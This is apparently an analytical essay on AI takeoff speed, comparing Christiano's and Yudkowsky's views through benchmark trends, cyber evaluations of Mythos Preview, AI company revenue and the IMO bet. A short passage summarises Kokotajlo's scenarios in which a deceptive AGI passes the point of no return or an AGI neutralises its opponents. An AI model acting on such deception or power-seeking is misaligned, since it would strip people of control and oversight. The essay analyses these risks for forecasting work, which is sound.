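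Even steady progress on the logit scale looks sudden in percentages. If a model's logit rises by 0.5 a month, a score that starts at 0.5% takes about six months to reach 10%, and people will probably describe the test as unsolved during that time. The score then rises from 10% to 90% in about nine months.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 makes the rise steeper still. The score on each level depends on the square of the ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets only 25% of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), so halving the number of actions can quadruple the score. Later levels also count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), so a model that solves only the easy first level of a game earns little credit. ARC Prize found that the best models play about as efficiently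 as people once they understand a game, so their score on a game tends to be very low or very high. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could finish.

Test designers also choose a low starting point. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A new test of this kind contains tasks that current models happen to fail and leaves out similar tasks that they can already do. The first scores are therefore lower than the models' general ability would suggest, and the next models will gain partly because they have different weaknesses.

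Developers work to raise their models' scores on well-known tests. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, says that market incentives push companies to optimise their models for public rankings. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models' training covered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 heavily, whether deliberately or accidentally. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's numbers for them, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor that numbering. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the correct ones. Scores then rise quickly on that kind of puzzle, but the model improves much less at other tasks.

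Some of the rise remains after these corrections. On the logit scale, the best score rose by about 6.0 on ARC-AGI-2 and 6.6 on FrontierMath Tier 4, in 14 months each, or a little under 0.5 a month. On ARC-AGI-3 it rose by 5.8 in less than six months, about twice as fast. Changing the memory settings alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 1.4 logits, as much as the difference between Opus 5 and Astra, so some of the faster pace may come from models that work better with an awkward harness. The rest looks like very rapid progress spread over several models from two companies. Astra's step was no larger than the two before it, though ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change".

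The logit scale treats a score as the odds of success on one kind of question, but an ARC-AGI-3 score also measures efficiency. Equal steps in logits also may not be equal steps in ability, especially near the ends of the scale. On a test with 43 problems, going from 41 right answers to 42 adds 0.7 logits, about as much as going from 14 to 21.

### Could benchmarks hide jumps?

Researchers' incentives might also make progress look *smoother* than it is. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* makes this argument using ImageNet, the image-recognition test that made AlexNet famous. Batch normalisation, a method of keeping the signals inside a network at a steady scale, was a relatively large advance, and removing it from current models would make them much worse. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The post argues that researchers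 stop tuning a system once it beats the record, because that is enough for a publication, so large and small ideas produce similar small steps on the graph.

If this is right, a smooth curve is weak evidence of how even or uneven the underlying discoveries are, and progress might become less smooth when researchers have other incentives. Changing the scale would not reveal the hidden advance either, because the improvement was also tiny in logits.

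The post concedes that the effect is weaker when a new method can easily beat the record by a wide margin, as seems to have happened with residual networks, a later design. One commenter replied that the incentive adds more points to the curve but doesn't prevent a real jump. Another expected many researchers to be working just as hard for tiny improvements shortly before AGI, which is Christiano's argument about crowded fields.

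The argument applies better to academic papers than to the companies that now set most records. OpenAI had no reason to stop improving Astra when it passed Opus 5's 30%, and Astra more than doubled that score. Publicity may even create the opposite bias. Wei observes in *Successful language model evals* that breakthroughs are often closely linked to a huge jump on some test. People who announce a breakthrough choose the test on which it helps most, so the most famous results will tend to exaggerate the general advance.

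### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The best independent evidence about its cyber skills comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

AISI estimates AI models' time horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both "substantially exceeded" the two trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated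 break or the start of a faster trend.

It also could not measure the size of the break well. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show where it would begin to fail. Experts estimated the length of most tasks without timing anyone. The earlier trend seems fairly solid, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

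AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Average progress rose from half of the steps to about two-thirds, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%. The larger jump in completed attacks is another effect of all-or-nothing scoring, although a complete attack is also what matters most to a victim.

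A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network. Neither network had active defenders, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump by combining about fifteen cyber tests into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some testers saw little difference between the two.

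The index mostly measures skill at exploiting known weaknesses, and Epoch AI is less sure about skill at finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 organisations that took part in Anthropic's programme or otherwise stood out reported 262% more serious weaknesses than their 2025 average. Some of the increase may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried the model, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

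Tests of other models give mixed results. The company AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the files containing six Mythos-linked weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 found one of them, once, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. In code-breaking, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) found a modest gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30 of 49 tasks, Sonnet 5 solved 37, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, solved 42.

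### Was Mythos a jump in general ability?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He thought Mythos's methods probably work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. He also objected that METR's time horizon requires only a 50% success rate. That objection applies less to AISI's cyber results, which use an 80% success rate.

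His statement about the ECI relies on a graph by Ramez Naam, who used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch AI's public scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that at least one older model's score on the graph doesn't match its public score. The post instead uses Anthropic's own version of the index, which does show a jump. It estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of that pace.

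Anthropic may have optimised its models for some of the internal tests in that index, which would exaggerate the gain. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend, and the post's author thinks Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. If four months counts as close, Marcus is right that the model was not far from the general trend. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because the gain in cyber skills was larger than the overall gain.

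All of these estimates are well below two years, the size that would count as a sign of discontinuity in a single release. The top of Epoch AI's interval for cyber skills is 13 months. No company was left far behind, since GPT-5.5 was also above AISI's trend and matched the first tested version of Mythos Preview on the simulated company network.

### How one field can jump while the index doesn't

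Astra more than doubled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but its ECI score was within a point of the existing trend. Similarly, o3 was years ahead on ARC-AGI-1 but close to the usual pace overall. Averaging explains much of why the index can stay smooth when one field jumps. In a plain average of ten fields, a two-year jump in one would raise the result by only 2.4 months of progress. The ECI uses a more complicated statistical model, but it also combines results from many subjects, which limits the effect of a gain in any one of them.

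This supports Grace's intuition that jumps in narrow trends average out in broad ones, but it also means that a smooth index can't rule out the kind of jump Yudkowsky worried about. He was concerned that a system might suddenly become able to do something decisive, and such a system might need to be far ahead in only one or two fields. A jump in grid puzzles is little cause for worry, but a seven-month jump in cyber skills gives defenders seven months less to prepare than the trend had led them to expect. Epoch AI thinks that if models like Mythos became widely available, software makers would have to fix vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

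## Revenue, investment and economic growth

The gradualists also expected AI to change the economy visibly before AGI, and Christiano defined a slow takeoff entirely by world output. Since 2022 the revenue of AI companies has grown very fast, but the world economy is still growing at its usual rate of about 3% a year.

### The doubling test in numbers

If output doubles in n years at a steady pace, its yearly growth is 2^(1/n) − 1.

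| Time to double | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, about the present rate |
| 14 years | 5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The World Bank puts last year's world output at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Doubling over four years would raise it to $236 trillion, compared with about $133 trillion at 3% annual growth.

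Growth does not have to be steady over the four years. Rates of 5%, 10%, 25% and 45% in successive years would also double output, and the first of those years would look like an ordinary boom. But the four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins, so a takeoff can count as fast under Christiano's test even if growth speeds up without a sudden break. For example, if output grew by 3%, 3%, 15% and 50% and then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as fast because output had risen by only 83% in the first four years.

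In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo searched for historical exceptions using estimates of world output mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Of the two apparent exceptions, the one that coincides with the start of farming depends on an extrapolation. In the last 15,000 years of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion it needed to double. At that rate, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far more than 24,000, which is four times the 6,000 years that the next doubling took.

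In one near miss, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. AI Impacts did not count it because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined for a while.

By this measure the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, which supports Christiano's view. However, most of the doublings in the record happened within an existing kind of economy. The closest precedents for a change as large as AGI are the arrival of farming and of industry. Industry was a slow takeoff and farming probably was not, so the two give little idea of what to expect from AGI.

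### Why ordinary growth fits both views

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until the world ended. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he counted output among the processes that stay smooth even when sudden events affect them (Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss the essay section by section). He thought only something like an AGI that builds its own molecular machinery could leave the trend without being pushed back onto it. Christiano wrote in a 2023 comment that, on both his view and Yudkowsky's, AI has a large effect on total output only fairly close to the period of explosive growth.

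In another comment, Christiano described a simple model that shows why. In the model, AI can fully replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant and starts AI output at 0.1% of it, roughly the ratio of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue to world output.

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
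|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 24% | 15% |
| 6 | 73% | 39% |
| 7 | 219% | 84% |
| 8 | 656% | 137% |

In the first two years, AI adds less to economic growth than growth usually varies between good and bad years. Four years later, growth is near 40%. These figures are only illustrative, because revenue is a poor proxy for output and nobody knows whether growth at this pace could last.

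Tripling each year is also roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff in this model. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so total output has almost doubled since then, and a little ordinary growth completes the doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, and there would be no four-year doubling before it, even though AI output had followed a smooth exponential.

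Partly because of cases like this, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as his doubling test defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he put the chance of an abrupt leap below 10%, and most of his other fast scenarios were close to the boundary between slow and fast. Failing the doubling test would therefore be much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than it seemed in 2018.

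Christiano thought several features of the real economy would make takeoff slower than in the model. The main one is complementarity, which means people and AI produce more together than separately. For example, if AI can do short tasks but not long ones, people who supervise it become more productive years before it can replace them. He gave this effect alone perhaps a 30% chance of making takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was too weak to matter, because a slow human step holds up everything around it and companies would gain most by removing it. That participant called the question a crux, and data on overall economic growth can't yet settle it.

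### How much of current growth comes from AI

Spending on data centres contributes more directly to measured output than any other part of the AI boom. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025. The $315 billion increase is about 0.27% of world output. If all of it were additional production, it would account for just under a tenth of 3% growth in world output.

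This estimate is rough. Some of the money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of the increase reflects higher prices. The estimate also leaves out AI investment by many other companies. The effect on the United States may be much larger, because $315 billion is about 1% of its roughly $30 trillion output, and the US economy usually grows by 2 or 3% a year. But statisticians subtract imported chips and equipment when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), and the four companies build some of their data centres abroad.

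Revenue from AI services is harder to convert into a growth figure. GDP counts only final products, so when a law firm buys a subscription to Claude, the payment shows up in GDP only through what the firm sells to its clients. The subscription may increase the firm's output a lot or hardly at all. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $22 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Even if that increase were all new output, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual world growth.

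Building data centres also raises economic output, whether or not the AI they run is useful. Christiano predicted growth from what AI systems produce. A construction boom could come before a slow takeoff, a fast one or a failed investment.

### The case against watching GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that economic growth is the wrong measure of both. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some AI abilities would lead to that point and some would speed up growth, each after a delay. Using growth as a proxy for danger would require showing that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

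He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Growth also requires new products, testing and factories, which take years, while power can change hands faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI out of the market. AI research might also move so quickly that dangerous systems exist before companies have finished deploying the earlier systems that would have raised growth.

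Kokotajlo pointed out that European states ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans by 1700, but economic growth picked up only around 1850. Christiano had once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that, on this analogy, the equivalent of the colonial conquests would happen before growth noticeably accelerated.

Two of his scenarios show how the doubling test could give the wrong answer. In the first, companies need years to deploy new AI. Many build highly profitable systems, smaller failures give warning, and everyone is alarmed. A deceptive AGI still gets past the point of no return before growth accelerates. Research then speeds up so much that growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although it has most of the features people hope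 for in a slow one.

In the second scenario, a government takes over its country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy immediately. Output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

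Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by five conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about risk, progress spread over many projects, and a world that is already strange and changing quickly. People could look for these conditions now, but they would disagree about how fully each has been met because none has a threshold. He accepted this drawback because he preferred a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else.

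Barnett added in a comment on the post that major technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo forced businesses into expensive reorganisation, so they may have lowered output and productivity at first. If AI follows this pattern, ordinary growth in its early years is weak evidence about how powerful it is.

In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano had told him that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one version and benefit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. ChatGPT's rapid spread supports the first half of this argument, since software can reach hundreds of millions of people without new factories. But a business can have access to a product without reorganising around it.

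Kokotajlo's argument makes GDP less useful as evidence for either side, because AI could be powerful while growth is still normal, and people could lose control even if GDP doubled over four years.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue responds to AI much sooner than total output does. Anthropic's accounts became public when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) with third-quarter results from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Operating costs before the third quarter are revenue plus operating loss.

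| Period | Revenue | Operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |

Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it was nearly four times the total for 2025, an annual rate of $68 billion.

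OpenAI's figures are less certain because it is still a private company. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI calculates this annualized figure by combining its active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use. The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the sum of their revenues is approximate.

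The combined revenue for the third quarter was $27 billion, more than five times the figure a year earlier. In Christiano's simple model, AI output that grows fivefold a year leads to a *fast* takeoff, because total output rises by only about a third in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If the rapid growth that makes AI visible in company accounts continued until AI was a large part of the economy, it could therefore also prevent the four-year doubling that Christiano expected.

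This rapid revenue growth may not last. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November, and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Hindustan Times attributes this largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Still, growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

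In 2021, Christiano ruled out an outcome in which someone spends $1 billion on AI and is soon earning $100 billion a year from it. According to Anthropic's accounts, its operating costs since the start of 2023 add up to about $51 billion, and its revenue is now $68 billion a year. Its yearly revenue is therefore about 1.3 times what it spent to reach that level, compared with 100 times in the outcome Christiano ruled out.

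Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive computing capacity rented at short notice, and that $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations also contributed. Companies competing for customers and chips are spending nearly as much as they earn, as one would expect in the crowded field Christiano described.

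### Christiano's revenue test

In his 2023 comment, Christiano proposed using the yearly revenue of general AI systems to learn about takeoff long before GDP changes. On the slow view, this revenue would grow to tens of trillions of dollars before AI is powerful enough to double world output every year. On the fast view, it would be smaller at that point, but he did not know how much smaller.

He guessed a range from $10 million, for "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, a little below the slow view's prediction. He spread the probability evenly on a log scale, so each of the six tenfold steps in the range had a one-sixth chance of containing the final figure.

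The rest is an application of Bayes' rule. If revenue reaches a certain level before takeoff, the fast view loses the share of its probability that lay below that level. The slow view loses nothing, because it predicted that revenue would pass every one of these levels. The evidence multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by a factor:

share used up = log₁₀(revenue ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6

factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share used up)

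Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to the $10 trillion ceiling, or a third of the range, which gave a factor of 3/2. He expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in 2025. He later offered to raise the ceiling to $100 trillion, which adds a seventh step.

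| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used up, $10 trillion ceiling | Factor, $10 trillion ceiling | Factor, $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| $118 billion | 68% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The $118 billion is OpenAI's November run rate plus Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of slow takeoff at about 76% with the lower ceiling and about 70% with the higher one.

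Errors in the revenue figure matter little on a logarithmic scale. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion, well above the later figure. Using that number raises the factor only from 3.1 to 3.2. The total leaves out Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, but even doubling it would give a factor of only 3.7. Some of Anthropic's sales probably go to other AI developers. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers are likely to include labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

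Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because a company doesn't record a sale when it uses its own AI. The choice of measure makes almost no difference for Anthropic, since its costs and revenue are nearly equal.

He acknowledged that until takeoff happens, the test can only favour slow takeoff. He compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it could end at any moment before then. Until the end comes, each passing day can only make Bob's view less likely. A long series of small gains for the slow view was therefore to be expected even if the fast view is correct, though this doesn't make the test unfair.

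### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who considers a fast takeoff likely, rejected the distribution itself. He does not think that today's language models are early versions of AGI, so his belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much such software will earn. In the same way, the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, and it would be wrong to treat the law as predicting a very wide range of half-lives and then count the measured value as evidence against it.

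Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed can't be so detached from existing AI. If software that isn't AGI transforms the world first, then takeoff was slow, and AGI in Byrnes's sense matters much less. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must believe that this software will stay below some level of impact, perhaps $10 trillion a year. They may think that only the growth from $1 trillion to $10 trillion is improbable, in which case revenue below $1 trillion isn't evidence against them. But he wanted to know what principle makes $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

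Byrnes suggested that language models might become as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then stop improving much, without changing how people should think about AGI. He also argued that the bottom of Christiano's range was never in doubt, because the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s. He thought passing $1 billion was therefore almost no evidence about the controversial prediction, that AI would earn trillions.

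Christiano did not find it obvious in advance that a model trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. Byrnes agreed that people who had not expected these abilities should change their minds. But he thought the $1 billion revenue figure added little evidence beyond the abilities themselves, because it was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year.

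The factor therefore depends on where a believer in fast takeoff would have expected revenue to stop. The table applies Christiano's formula to $118 billion under several starting assumptions. The last three illustrate Byrnes's criticism, but he did not endorse any of them.

| Where revenue might stop under fast takeoff | Factor for slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.1 |
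| Anywhere from $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 |
| Anywhere from $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 |
| Anywhere from $60 billion to $10 trillion | 1.2 |
| Only between $1 trillion and $10 trillion | 1.0 |

Byrnes is right that a general belief in fast takeoff does not imply Christiano's distribution. The factor of 3.1 measures how badly the version of the fast view that Christiano chose has done. But Byrnes's examples of obvious revenue no longer account for what AI earns, because two companies now earn about twice his figure for the whole translation industry. A defender of fast takeoff who denies that $118 billion counts against the view has to say that AI well short of AGI could always have been expected to earn this much, which was not a common position in 2021.

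A less arbitrary version of the fast view expects AGI so soon that revenue cannot become large first. Christiano thought this was the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting much about existing systems. Every further year of revenue growth without AGI weakens it. The evidence would also become much stronger near the top of the range. At $1 trillion a year, Christiano's own distribution gives a factor of six, and the evidence would also start to count against the view of people like Byrnes who expect a plateau.

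### Investment, adoption and profits

Discussing how revenue relates to the doubling test, Christiano wrote that tens of trillions of dollars of AI revenue before transformative AI would make slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how investors valued future AI. At the time, he put the total value of AGI as a technology in the low hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, more than any company before it, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

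These valuations and the plans behind them depend on revenue growing much larger. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or roughly thirteen times its current yearly revenue. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or fifteen times its annualized revenue. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors, so part of the money invested in the company returns to them as payment for computing. The commitments are good evidence of what investors and managers expect, but not independent evidence that AI is already producing value on that scale.

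The pace of investment also matters for the argument about crowded fields. Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Capital spending by the four largest investors is a different measure, but its planned growth of 77% in 2026 is far below a tenfold increase. The investment has been spread over several years, and many companies have had time to respond.

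AI use by ordinary businesses has grown much more slowly than AI companies' revenue. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. AI companies' revenue multiplied several times over a period not much longer. That revenue also comes from consumers and other countries, but the contrast suggests that much of the growth came from existing customers spending more.

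The effect on profits is harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The survey relies on managers' own estimates, and the share could stay flat even if gains grew at companies that already had some. Still, a flat share is what one would expect if Barnett was right that businesses pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it.

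Nobody has built AGI yet, but AI's economic effects are already visible in its developers' revenue, in stock markets and in construction. This meets a modest version of Christiano's prediction that AI would earn very large sums before AGI, although $118 billion is about a hundredth of the $10 trillion at which he thought a fast takeoff would become considerably less feasible. AI has not yet visibly affected world growth or the profits of most businesses, and the prediction of a four-year doubling remains untested.

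Even under optimistic forecasts, the prediction about a four-year doubling of world output would remain untested for some years. The research firm IDC estimates that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Anthropic cited this figure in its prospectus as probably too low, but it was selling shares and had an interest in a high estimate. Spread over six years, $22.5 trillion is about 3% of current world output a year, and a four-year doubling would require more than thirty times as much additional output.

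## Recorded bets and forecasts

Surprise at a result is evidence of a discontinuity only when the result was also far above the trend that forecasters could have extrapolated, because people can misjudge the slope of a steady trend. A lack of surprise doesn't rule out a jump, since people may have seen the threshold coming.

In the comments on the debate that Yudkowsky and Christiano published in 2021, Barnett plotted language models' scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend, and Barnett thought OpenAI's marketing might explain much of the excitement. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that OpenAI had hardly publicised the paper. He argued that GPT-3 shocked people who had expected the gains from larger models to run out. If he is right, much of the surprise came from those gains continuing.

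Bets and published forecasts help here because they record what people expected before they knew the result.

### The terms of the olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students. It has six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the IMO after failing to agree on bets closer to their main dispute. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion training run to happen before people had dealt with the danger from AI. Yudkowsky then suspected that he was more optimistic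 than Christiano about computers proving theorems.

Christiano initially put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 below 4%. The forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano then looked through recent exams and noticed that solving four of the six problems had often been enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and gave 4% to a stricter condition, that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

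Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The AI had to exist before the olympiad it attempted, and it had to reach the gold-medal standard within the competition's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky forecast only the technical ability, because he did not want to predict whether a developer would publish its system.

Problem 6 counted as the "hardest problem", with two exceptions. Problem 3 counted instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

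They measured the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the weight of one forecaster relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16% / 8%), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that readers reweight the two men's views accordingly. After an objection, he agreed that this was too strong, since neither had thought carefully about the question.

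### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that they earned a silver medal with 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, so they would have exceeded the time limit even with a gold-medal score.

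The systems solved four problems, including problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. They still did not meet Christiano's harder condition. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, his rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and the systems had solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that an experimental model had scored 35 points at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score for a version of Google's Gemini, and the president of the IMO confirmed it. Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math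 Olympiad*. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6.

| Result | Gold (Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16%) | Hardest problem (Christiano 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024: 28 points | Not met: one point short and over the time limit | Not met: failed problem 3 |
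| OpenAI, 2025: 35 points | Met, by OpenAI's account | Not met: failed problem 6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: 35 points | Met, with the IMO's confirmation | Not met: failed problem 6 |

Yudkowsky won the bet. A question about the bet on the prediction market Manifold was due to settle if either man acknowledged a success, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that it settled with Christiano's confirmation.

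Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem held up. In 2022, a former olympiad medallist told him that his probabilities for winning gold and for solving the hardest problem were too close together, because a program could win gold on the more mechanical problems and still fail at the hardest combinatorics. Another commenter expected AI to solve the hardest problem before it won gold. The 2025 results support the medallist's view that gold would come first, although the winning models were not the specialised solvers he had in mind.

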